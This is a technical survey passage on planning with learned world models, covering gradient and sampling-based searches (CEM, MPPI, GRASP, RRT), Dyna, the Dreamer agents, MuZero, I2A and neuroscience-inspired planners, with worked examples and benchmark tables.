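Searching through the model for a sequence of actions assumes that the hidden state correctly describes the present situation, which the agent often has to infer from a series of ambiguous observations. In 1996 Jun Tani gave a mobile robot a recurrent forward model that learned the structure of its workspace from a laser range finder, and the robot used the model to plan routes to chosen goals. The same range reading can fit several places, so such a planner depends on what the hidden state has retained from earlier in the route.

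*Learning, Planning, and Control in a Monolithic Neural Event Inference Architecture* (Butz, Bilkey and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to infer the situation as well as the actions. Its scheme, REPRISE, steers a simulated vehicle towards a target without being given the vehicle's type. The vehicle can be a rocket, which has two working motors and has to counteract gravity; a stepper, which has four motors and no momentum; or a glider, which has four motors and keeps drifting without friction. A recurrent network takes the position, the motor commands and three context inputs that stand for the type of vehicle, and predicts how the position will change.

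At every time step, the program reruns the last 20 steps and compares the predictions with what happened. It passes the errors back through the network to adjust the context inputs and the hidden state at the start of those steps, while the weights and past commands stay fixed. After 20 rounds, it runs the network forward to the present and predicts the next seven steps. It then passes the distance to the target back through the network to adjust the planned motor commands, again for 20 rounds, and the vehicle carries out the first command.

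The vehicles moved in a space of 3 by 2 units. With an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates protect its memory, the average distance to the target after 150 steps was 0.006 whether the network received the correct vehicle type or had to infer it. Inferring the type increased the distance at the start of a run, so the average over all 150 steps was 0.072 instead of about 0.06. Correcting only the context inputs and not the hidden state gave a final distance of 0.024 at best, so both corrections seem to have been necessary.

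Butz and colleagues also trained networks that never received the vehicle type, even during training. The vehicles these networks controlled ended 0.0027 from the target on average, and switching off the context inference raised this distance to about 0.1. The inferred context values formed three partly overlapping clusters, one for each vehicle, but they often drifted once the vehicle had reached its target. A stepper and a glider look the same when they stand still with their motors off, so the recent past no longer contains information that could correct the estimate. Butz and colleagues suggest choosing motor commands partly to gain information about the situation.

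### Why gradients fail on long rollouts

A seven-step rollout is short. In a longer one, the derivative of the final state s_T with respect to an early action is a long product:

∂s_T/∂aₜ = (∂s_T/∂s_T₋₁) · … · (∂sₜ₊₂/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂sₜ₊₁/∂aₜ)

If every factor between states is 0.9, 50 of them multiply to about 0.005, and the search hardly changes the early actions. This problem is called the vanishing gradient. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 117, and the gradient is said to explode. The search then needs step sizes small enough for the early actions, which are far too small for the late ones. Training a recurrent network on long recordings has the same problem.

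Wu, Say and Sanner (2019), in *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models*, chained copies of a learned non-recurrent model into one recurrent network and optimised the actions by backpropagation. To counter vanishing gradients, they used units that output either zero or their input unchanged, so an active unit multiplies the derivative by 1 and does not shrink it. After every update, the program clipped each action to its permitted range.

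Local minima need a different remedy. If a robot faces a wall and the goal is directly behind that wall, the plan that drives straight into the wall ends close to the goal. Any slightly different plan ends further away, so the gradient points back to the wall, even though a plan that goes around it would reach the goal. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, found the same pattern in Push-T, the block-pushing task, where successful trajectories often have to move away from the goal first.

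Wu and colleagues started the search from many random plans at once and kept the best result. In one of their tasks, a vehicle crosses a square area that slows it near the centre. After 20 updates the plan still led straight through the slow zone, but after 320 it went around and arrived one step sooner. Every small sideways shift improved the plan immediately, which would not happen if a wall blocked the way.

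They also had an exact planner, which finds the provably best plan for the learned model, so they could check how much the gradient search missed. The gradient plans were worse than this optimum but better than the plans the exact planner produced when it was allowed to stop within 20% of the optimum. On the largest navigation problem, the exact planner sometimes found no valid plan, while the gradient search still beat a hand-written rule.

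### Sampling plans instead of differentiating them

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses no derivatives. It draws many plans at random, keeps the best and draws new plans near those. PlaNet, the agent of Hafner and colleagues, plans with it on the RSSM in these steps:

1. For each of the next 12 actions, start with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these distributions and run each through the model.
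3. Add up the predicted rewards along each rollout and keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals.
4. Replace each action's mean and standard deviation with those of the 100 sequences, and return to step 2.
5. After ten rounds, carry out the mean of the first action.

Suppose CEM is searching for a single push, the best push is 3, and the first draws are −1, 0, 1 and 2. It keeps the best two, 1 and 2, which have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the next draws are 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the mean rises to 2.25 and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. If the draws keep to this pattern, the mean approaches 3. The same draws would also lead to 3 if the best push were 10, because the spread halves in every round and the mean can't move any further. CEM can therefore settle too early, and how easily this happens depends on the number of samples, the share it keeps and the initial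 spread.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a close relative. It also draws random variations of a plan, but instead of keeping a fixed number it averages all of them, with weights that depend on their predicted costs:

a ← Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

Jᵢ is the predicted cost of sequence aᵢ, and the temperature λ controls how strongly the weights favor low-cost plans. For two plans with costs 1 and 2 and a λ of 0.5, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A very small λ would put nearly all the weight on the lower-cost plan, and a very large one would weight both almost equally. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, an agent from 2024 that uses MPPI and adds a learned value function at the end of each rollout. The score can then include reward beyond the last imagined step.

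CEM and MPPI need only the score of each plan, so they work with binary rewards and with jagged losses whose gradients would be misleading. However, both methods average many plans. If some good plans pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average plan runs into it, much as the average of two correct arm postures missed the target. Further rounds can resolve this if the search happens to settle on one side. These methods also take a lot of computation, with PlaNet's search using 120,000 model steps for every decision.

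### Replanning, and what PlaNet achieved with it

Model predictive control (MPC) means carrying out only the beginning of a plan and then planning again from the new observation. It works with any of these searches and compensates for some of the model's errors. Suppose a motor moves a hand along a rail by exactly the commanded amount, x' = x + a, but the model predicts x + 2a. If the hand is at 0 and the target is 3, the planner commands 1.5, and the hand gets only halfway. From there the planner commands 0.75, then 0.375, and the hand closes in on the target although the model never improves.

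Replanning cannot correct every error, though. If the model predicts x + 0.5a instead, the planner commands 6 and the hand overshoots to 6. The next command, −6, returns the hand to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

PlaNet replans after each action. Thrun and colleagues reused the rest of the old plan, but Hafner and colleagues start each new search from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. Each planned action lasts two to eight simulator steps, so the 12 planned actions cover 24 to 96 steps. The table compares PlaNet's scores on six control tasks, each out of 1,000, with those of two model-free agents and of CEM using the true simulator instead of the learned model.

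| Method | Training episodes | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Finger | Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C (model-free, body positions as input) | 100,000 | 558 | 285 | 214 | 129 | 105 | 311 |
| D4PG (model-free, images) | 100,000 | 862 | 967 | 524 | 985 | 980 | 968 |
| PlaNet (images) | 1,000 | 821 | 832 | 662 | 700 | 930 | 951 |
| CEM with the true simulator | 0 | 850 | 964 | 656 | 825 | 993 | 994 |

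PlaNet stood out in 2019 for how little data it needed. It came close to D4PG on most tasks with a hundredth of the episodes, and it beat A3C on all six. The last row shows the scores for planning with the true simulator, which helps to separate the model's errors from the limits of the search. On Cheetah, PlaNet did as well as the planner with the true simulator, so a better model would probably not have helped much there. On Reacher and Finger it scored more than 100 points below that planner, which suggests that errors in the learned model were the cause. On Finger, though, even the planner with the true simulator scored 160 points less than D4PG, a trained policy that does no search. A search of this length can evidently miss something that a policy learns over 100,000 episodes.

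Hafner and colleagues also tried a simpler search that draws 1,000 action sequences once and picks the best. It did worse than CEM on all six tasks. But CEM runs ten times as many rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CEM's advantage came from refining the plans and how much from trying more of them.

### Making gradient search reliable

World models for images have grown since PlaNet, so running thousands of rollouts per decision now takes a lot of compute. This has renewed interest in planning with gradients, which improves a plan with one rollout and one backward pass. Much of the recent work uses DINO-WM, a world model whose transition network is a transformer that works on image features. Gradient and sampling searches only need to call the model repeatedly, so they also apply to recurrent models, but the figures below come from other kinds of network.

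In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that plain gradient search often produced plans that reached the goal in the model but not in the simulator. They considered two explanations. The search might lead the model into situations absent from its training data, or the loss might be too rough a function of the actions, since training on next-state prediction does nothing to make it smooth.

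The researchers tried a remedy for each explanation. For the first, they ran the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and trained the model on the results. Success rates stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on a task with a wall, and improved only in a maze. For the second, they computed which small changes to a recorded state and action would most increase the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original outcome despite these changes. The loss surface became visibly smoother, and success rose from 76% to 92% on Push-T, from 80% to 96% on the wall task and from 68% to 98% in the maze. CEM with the original model reached 92%, 82% and 92% on the same tasks and took about ten times as long. Roughness therefore seems to be the larger problem in these tasks, although the second remedy could also have made the model more accurate near its training data.

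Psenka and colleagues left the model as it was and changed the search. Their planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate states as unknowns along with the actions. If the hand on the rail has to get from 0 to 6 in three steps, the search can start by guessing that it will pass through 2 and 4. Each action then only has to connect two neighbouring positions. In general the search minimises

Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

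where F is the model, the first state is the current one and the last is the goal. No derivative has to pass through the whole rollout, and a graphics processor can compute all the steps in parallel. The guessed states may be impossible at first and lead straight through a wall, for example, so GRASP adds random noise to them during the search, which helps it to find other routes.

The derivatives with respect to the states were unreliable, because a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make the model predict the goal as the next state, with no action at all. GRASP therefore blocks these derivatives and uses only the ones with respect to actions. However, Psenka and colleagues prove that no loss that ignores the state derivatives can have only physically consistent trajectories as its minima. Blocking the derivatives also tends to make the search settle near its current rollout,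 even if that rollout ends far from the goal, so GRASP adds a term that pulls each one-step prediction towards the goal. Every 100 updates, it recomputes the states with a full rollout and runs some ordinary gradient descent through it. Without these periodic corrections, success on Push-T at a horizon of 40 fell from 59% to 1.6%.

The percentages of successful plans on Push-T show how quickly every method declines as the plans get longer:

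| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

At a horizon of 50 steps, the median successful search took 15 seconds with GRASP and 96 seconds with CEM. Psenka and colleagues measured success under the learned model, so errors in the model's predictions don't explain the searches that failed.

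Other planners combine sampling with gradients. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* lists several, including GradCEM, which improves every sampled plan with gradient steps before each new round, and CEM-GD, which draws one batch of plans and then refines only the best. Sampling makes the search less likely to start in a bad region, and the gradient steps make fine adjustments that would otherwise take many more samples.

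### Growing a tree towards the goal

For tasks that require a detour, an older method from robotics keeps many unfinished plans instead of a single average plan. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) applies this method to DINO-WM. The planner builds a tree whose root is the current state. It repeatedly picks a state in the tree, samples an action, uses the model to predict the next state, and adds that state as a new branch. When a branch comes close enough to the goal, the planner uses the actions along it as the plan. With a recurrent model, each branch would also have to store its own hidden state.

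How the tree grows depends on which state the planner extends. One version, RRT, draws a random target and extends the state nearest to it. States at the edge of unexplored regions are nearest to many targets, so the tree spreads outwards. Another version, KPIECE, divides a simplified map of the states into cells and prefers cells that contain few branches. In a small share of choices, both versions directly select states near the goal. The tree can contain only actions that the program happened to draw, so a short CEM search then refines the finished plan.

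On Push-T, KPIECE with polishing solved 49 of 50 problems in a median of 3.4 seconds, while CEM solved 46 in 13.3 seconds. The two methods also solved similar numbers of problems on the three other simulated tasks. KPIECE solved 45 and CEM 44 on the task with a wall, 25 and 23 with a rope, and 49 and 50 in the maze. KPIECE's main advantage on these tasks was speed, partly because a tree search can stop as soon as it finds a plan, while CEM always completes its rounds.

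The difference in success was larger on a real robot arm that had to push a cube across a table. RRT with polishing solved 29 of 30 problems, while CEM and MPPI solved 23 each. In ten of the problems, the arm had to go around the cube before pushing it, so it seemed to make no progress for more than half of the movement. RRT solved nine of these, and the other two methods solved five each. Ten problems are too few to measure the size of the advantage, but failures would be expected in such problems because CEM and MPPI do not favor plans that have yet to show progress.

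### Learning how to improve a plan

CEM, MPPI and gradient descent revise a plan by fixed rules. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to learn the rule instead. The network in their planner, RP1, takes the current plan, the predicted cost of its final state, and the derivative of that cost with respect to each action, and outputs a change to the plan. The cost is a separately learned estimate of how many steps remain to the goal.

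RP1 starts with a plan of zeros, whereas the experience network of 1990 learned to make the first guess. RP1 then improves the plan eight times. With the initial evaluation, this takes nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM, the strongest competitor. Training backpropagates the error through the frozen world model and adjusts the network's weights so that its final plans have a low predicted cost. Because the network never receives the current state or the goal directly, it cannot learn to map situations to actions, as a policy would. It has to learn how to use a cost and a gradient to improve a plan.

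Sommer and Schilling tested RP1 on two world models that predict latent states from images. With one of them, LeWorldModel, RP1 moved a cube to a target 25 steps away in 92.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for CEM using the same learned cost. An agent that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these trials, so the gap is wider than it looks. In another task, the agent had to go through a doorway into a second room. For goals 100 steps away, RP1 succeeded in 99.3% of trials and CEM in 73.0%. When CEM minimised the plain distance between latent states instead of the learned cost, it succeeded in only 13.3%. Much of the improvement on that task therefore came from the learned cost rather than from RP1's search method.

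RP1 planned 13 times faster than CEM for a single robot, and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one graphics processor. The speed-up is much smaller than the thousandfold reduction in rollouts because a graphics processor can run CEM's samples in parallel, while RP1 must make its corrections one after another. RP1 must also be retrained for each world model and goal distance, and it can learn to exploit errors in the model it trains on.

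It is also unclear how many of its 9,000 rollouts CEM needed, since Sommer and Schilling took the number from earlier work and did not test smaller ones. Gao and colleagues tested smaller numbers on Push-T with DINO-WM, where CEM solved 46 of 50 problems with 9,000 rollouts per plan, 43 with 3,000, 21 with 500 and none with 300. If this carries over to RP1's tasks, CEM could have done nearly as well with 3,000 rollouts, but nowhere near as well with nine.

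## Policies trained inside the model, and networks that choose when to consult it

The planners described so far run the model while the agent waits to act. An agent can also use the model in advance, by training a policy on simulated experience. Choosing an action then takes a single pass through the policy network.

### Practice between real steps

Dyna, a design from 1990, was an early agent of this kind. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that runs sometimes on the real world and sometimes on a learned model of it. The agent picks a state, chooses an action, and gets the next state and a reward from either the world or the model. It then updates its estimate of how good the action was. Real steps also update the model. One version, Dyna-Q, uses the same rule for real and imagined steps:

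Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [r + γ · max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a)]

Q(x, a) is the estimated value of action a in state x, y is the next state, r is the reward, and β is the learning rate. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose a corridor has four positions, and reaching the goal at position 4 earns a reward of 1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first trip gives a value of 1 to the last move, from 3 to 4, and no value to the earlier moves. Without a model, the agent has to walk the corridor again before the move from 2 to 3 gets its value of 0.9, but with a model it can replay that move in imagination right away, and then the move from 1 to 2, which gets 0.81.

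The textbook maze described earlier showed how much such practice speeds up learning. In a similar maze, Sutton compared two agents using Dyna-AHC, a related version of Dyna, halfway through their second trip. The agent without imagined practice had learned only the final move, while the one that took 100 imagined steps for each real step already had a policy for much of the maze.

In two further experiments, Sutton changed the maze after the agents had learned it. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, Dyna-AHC earned almost no further reward, but two versions of Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps. In the other experiment, he opened a shortcut and left the old path usable. An agent that kept to the old path saw nothing that contradicted its model, so it had no reason to look elsewhere. The only version that found the shortcut added a bonus of ε√n to the reward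 of an action that the agent had not tried for n steps, with ε setting the size of the bonus. The extra exploration slightly reduced the agent's reward while the maze stayed the same.

These agents stored their models and values in tables and always knew their exact position. A robot with a camera has neither advantage.

### The Dreamer loop

The Dreamer agents apply the same idea to images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. Its world model is recurrent, a version of the RSSM with a GRU at its core. Two more networks read the model's state, which combines the hidden state and the latent state. The actor is a policy, and the critic is a value function. Training repeats these steps:

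1. The agent acts in the environment. It updates its hidden state with every observation, samples each action from the actor without looking ahead, and stores the experience.
2. The world model trains on stretches of stored experience.
3. Starting from the states in those stretches, the model imagines 16 steps. The actor chooses the actions, and the model predicts the next latent states, the rewards and whether the episode continues.
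4. The critic learns to predict the return, which is the discounted total of future rewards, from each imagined state.
5. The actor learns to make actions with a better return than expected more likely. The agent then collects new data with the improved actor.

Because imagination starts from remembered states, the rollouts can cover every stage of a long task although each lasts only 16 steps. Keeping them short also limits how far prediction errors can build up. For rewards beyond the last imagined step, DreamerV3 relies on the critic. Leaving aside episodes that end early, it estimates the return backwards from the end of the rollout:

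Rₜ = rₜ + γ [(1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward for the action at step t, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the state that follows, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout instead of that value. At the last state, R is the critic's value. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away is discounted to 74% of its size.

For example, a rollout might have two actions, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The predicted rewards are 0 and 1, and the critic gives the second state a value of 0.4 and the last state a value of 2. The return from the second state is then 1 + 2 = 3, and the return from the first is 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7. If the critic had predicted 1.0 for the first state, the first action was 0.7 better than expected. Training then raises the probability of that action and moves the critic's prediction towards 1.7.

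Jordan and Rumelhart's controller learned from the model's derivatives, but DreamerV3's actor learns only from the returns of the actions it sampled. No derivatives need to pass through the rollout to the actor, so it avoids the vanishing and exploding gradients of long chains. Its updates depend on the size of the rewards, which differs widely between tasks, so DreamerV3 divides the returns by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It does this only when the spread exceeds 1, because dividing by a very small spread would amplify noise in tasks where rewards are rare.

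DreamerV3 used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. In the mazes and related tasks of DMLab, it scored higher after 100 million frames than two specialised model-free agents did after a billion. In tests on 14 tasks, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. A model trained this way can be used for several tasks, because much of what it learns does not depend on any particular reward.

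### Two ways to a diamond

The best-known test of the Dreamer agents is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world, and the player must obtain 12 items in sequence, from a log to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned without human recordings and received a reward of 1 for each new item. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on one graphics processor. Three model-free agents got no further than the iron pickaxe.

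The researchers made one part of the game easier by letting blocks break within a few steps. Normally the player has to hold a button for hundreds of steps to break a block. An untrained policy that picks among 25 actions at random would hold it for 400 steps with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. DreamerV3 found a diamond in every training run, but *TransDreamerV3* notes that it succeeds in episodes only occasionally and suggests that its recurrent state may not retain enough over such long tasks.

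*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which has a transformer instead of a recurrent network. Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, first to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks. In the last phase, the researchers froze the transformer and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts alone, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitated behaviour.

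Two precautions kept the model's predictions dependent on the actions. The policy receives the current task as an input, but the part of the network that predicts the future does not. Otherwise the model could learn that a player with the task "mine iron" tends to get iron, whatever the player does. The researchers also excluded an extra selection of successful recordings from the prediction training, because training on them would make the forecasts too optimistic.

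In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% and an iron pickaxe in 29%. A vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. Compared with imitation alone, imagined practice raised the success rate and shortened the time to each item, with larger gains for harder items. The 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's results, because Dreamer 4 had to play with an ordinary mouse and keyboard and could not correct its model by playing.

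To test Dreamer 4's model separately, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and succeeded in 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, it keeps only 9.6 seconds of video in memory, and the items in the inventory sometimes change without cause.

### Tree search in MuZero

MuZero trains a policy too, but it also searches before each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

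- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The first turns past observations into a starting hidden state. The second is the recurrent part, which takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third gives each hidden state an estimated value and a probability for every possible move. The hidden states don't have to contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves.

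The search grows a tree of imagined moves from the current state. In each simulation, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a move it has not tried, uses g to add the resulting state, and uses f to estimate that state's value. It then updates the average value of every move on the path. In simplified form, the score that decides which move to follow is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

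Q is the average value found so far, P the policy's probability for the move, n the number of visits to the move, N the total visits to all moves from that state, and c a constant.

A low probability from the policy delays a move but does not exclude it from the search. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and c is 1. After nine visits to A with an average value of 0.5, A scores 0.74 and the untried B scores 0.6, so the search follows A again. If A's average stays at 0.5, its score falls to 0.71 after 13 visits while B's rises to 0.72, and the search tries B.

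After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses a real move with probabilities based on how often the search visited each one. These visit counts also train the policy. If the policy gave a move 20% but it received 60% of the visits, training pushes the policy towards 60%, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Training runs the model five imagined steps ahead and backpropagates the errors in reward, value and policy through all five.

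In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, an earlier program that used the same kind of search but had the rules of the game. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best model-free agent in 42 of them. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, a trained MuZero could search for 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds during training, and still match a search that used the true rules. In Atari, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and the policy played well even without search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists descendants of MuZero for learning from fixed recordings, for random environments and for complex action spaces.

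### What the search contributes

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves while it gathers data, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained variants on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, two Atari games, simulated robots and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The scores run from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for the full MuZero, and the table gives the medians.

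| Search for training targets | Search while gathering data | Search in final play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| full | no | no | 68.5 |
| one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| full | yes | no | 90.3 |
| full | yes | yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from using search during training. By the end of training, the policy had learned so much from search that removing it from final play lowered performance by less than ten points. Search in final play helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum.

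The search did not need to be deep either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the policies still performed reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban. These tasks may need less foresight than they seem to, and Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning.

They also replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in turn and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed, even when this search used the true simulator instead of the learned model. The likely cause is that the value function was trained mostly on states that MuZero's own policy reaches, so its estimates for the results of unusual actions were poor. A search that picks the highest estimate will then often pick an overestimate. MuZero's usual search avoids much of this problem because the policy steers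 it towards familiar actions.

The same weakness limited search in new situations, because even a correct model is not enough if the values at the ends of the branches are wrong. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game gained only slightly from searching with the learned model in unfamiliar mazes. Searching with the true simulator helped more, particularly after training on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

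### Rollouts as evidence

MuZero and CEM use a fixed rule to turn predictions into a decision. A network can instead learn how to interpret rollouts, as in I2A, the agent introduced in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), I2A has two pathways. One estimates what to do directly from the current observation, as a model-free agent does. The other runs a fixed, pretrained model to produce several rollouts and turns them into features. The policy and the value function receive the output of both pathways and learn from real reward.

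In one test on Sokoban, the researchers gave the agent a deliberately poor model, a smaller network whose imagined frames accumulated errors as the rollout went on. The agent performed about as well as it did with the good model. A search that treated the predicted rewards as accurate did much worse with the poor model.

The earlier cart model, which predicted only half the effect of every push, shows how this is possible. A network that receives the model's predictions and learns from real outcomes can learn to double the predicted effect. If the predictions become useless after a few steps, it can learn to ignore the later ones. But the network can only correct errors that follow a pattern, and it has to learn the correction from real experience. If someone replaced the model with a better one, the old correction would cause errors.

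### Deciding when to pause

I2A imagines at every step, whereas Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar built a recurrent agent that can choose when to imagine. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), the agent navigates towards a goal, and at each moment it can either move or imagine a sequence of actions sampled from its own policy. The imagined sequence becomes an input to the recurrent network and changes its hidden state. The weights don't change during this process, so any effect on the next move comes through the hidden state.

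Imagining takes time that the agent could spend moving. Suppose a rollout takes 0.1 seconds and a wrong turn wastes 1.6 seconds. If a rollout lowers the chance of a wrong turn from 50% to 25%, it saves 0.4 seconds on average and is worth the pause. If the agent already chooses correctly 95% of the time, even a perfect rollout saves only 0.08 seconds on average, less than it takes to run, so the agent should move without it. The agent learned when to pause from reward, without anyone programming such a rule into it.

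Jensen and colleagues compared the agent with people who performed the same kind of task. The agent tended to imagine more on moves where people thought for longer. This supports the view that people, too, pause when the expected benefit outweighs the lost time. It doesn't show what they do during the pause, since other ways of deliberating could produce similar thinking times.

The agent's rollouts also resembled hippocampal replay in rodents. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, contains place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. During replay, these cells fire in rapid sequence, as if the animal were moving along a path. In the model, the recurrent network corresponds to the prefrontal cortex and the rollouts to replay.

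Human data are consistent with this. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people's brains replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. But planning can explain only some replay, because after people learned the result of their choice, replay favoured paths they had visited less often recently, which would help preserve memories.

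### Finding a way with grid cells

*REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025), a model of animal navigation, uses a recurrent network both to predict movement and to choose it. The model is based on grid cells, neurons that become active at many locations arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Different groups of grid cells have patterns of different sizes. One part of the network learned to update simulated grid-cell activity from the animal's speed and direction. In this report's terms, that part is a forward model, with grid-cell activity as the state and movement as the action.

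A second part, the planner, receives the current grid-cell activity and the activity at the goal. It outputs a speed and a direction, the forward model computes the resulting activity, and the cycle repeats until the imagined position reaches the goal. Training used only pairs of places that the animal could travel between in one second. The planner still found its way between places 10 or 20 seconds apart on a trajectory, and it took shortcuts that were not part of that trajectory.

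Short moves can add up to a long route because the grid patterns have different sizes. For example, on a one-dimensional track, three patterns might repeat every 30, 80 and 220 centimetres, with the goal 50 centimetres ahead of the animal. Each pattern can indicate only the nearest place that matches the goal. That place is 10 centimetres behind the animal for the smallest pattern, 30 behind for the middle one and 50 ahead for the largest. The average is a step of about 3 centimetres towards the goal. Once the goal is less than 40 centimetres away, the middle pattern also points forward and the average grows. Wang and colleagues prove for one dimension that this averaging always brings the animal closer to the goal if there are enough patterns of suitable sizes.

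The network also included place cells and cells that respond to what the animal senses. A sensory cue from the goal was enough to recall the matching grid-cell activity, so the planner can in principle get its target from a remembered smell or sight. As the imagined position moved, the network reconstructed what the animal would sense along the way.

REMI's planner is closer to a policy than to a search, because it produces one route without comparing it with others. This works in an open room, where heading for the goal is always right. The model cannot avoid walls, so it has not been tested on the detours that make greedy planners fail. Wang and colleagues also trained the grid-cell activity directly instead of letting it emerge, and assumed a room no larger than the scale of the largest pattern.

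### What it costs to change the goal

A trained policy is hard to beat on a fixed task. DreamerV3's trained policy matched TD-MPC2, which searches before every action, on 20 simulated robot tasks with body measurements as input, and it scored higher with images as input. Most of the policies that Hamrick and colleagues trained also lost little performance without a search.

The planner of Thrun and colleagues needed no retraining for a new goal, whereas a Dreamer actor would have to be retrained. Because that training happens in the model, it might not need any new real experience, but the model must already predict whatever the new goal depends on. A designer can also make the goal an input to the policy, as in REMI and Dreamer 4. This works for goals similar to those in training. Dreamer 4 can switch between its 20 tasks, but its designers wrote the sequence of tasks that leads to the diamond.

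Search alone does not make an agent adaptable either. MuZero searches before every move, but its rewards, values and suggested moves all come from networks trained for one objective. If the objective changed from winning a game of Go to losing it, the search would still favor winning moves. A planner can switch to a new goal immediately only if it scores plans with a measure that can be changed without training, such as the distance between the predicted state and a chosen one. Distance is often a poor guide when the route involves a detour. A learned value function could correct for this, but it also has to fit the new goal.

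How often the agent will pursue the same goal also matters. If training a policy took a billion imagined steps and a search took 120,000 per decision, as PlaNet's does, the policy would save computation only after about 8,300 decisions. A robot that repeats one movement all day would reach that number quickly. For an errand that takes 50 decisions and never comes up again, searching would use less than 1% of the computation needed to train a policy.

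## Planning within familiar behaviour when the model covers only part of the world

Recordings of a robot usually cover a small part of what its body can do. If a tutor guides an arm through 120 movements, a model can learn to predict how those movements continue. But a planner may propose joint sequences unlike any of them, and the model's predictions for those sequences can be badly wrong. In *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, Matsumoto and Tani (2020) asked how an agent that has practised only some movements can reach new goals. Their method, GLean (goal-directed latent variable inference), searches for plans among movements that resemble the practised ones.

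### Searching over habits instead of actions

Suppose every recorded run of the cart starts at rest at position 0 and consists of two pushes, c and then −c, where c varies between runs. The cart always stops at position c. A network can learn to generate a whole run, both pushes and positions, from the single number c. To reach position 3, the planner only has to find c = 3, and the cart brakes on arrival because it did so in every recording. Unless the goal also included velocity, a planner that searched over the two pushes separately could instead choose 1.5 and 0, and the cart would reach 3 still moving at a speed of 1.5.

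If a task required the cart to arrive at that speed, the network could not generate the run, even though the cart could easily perform it.

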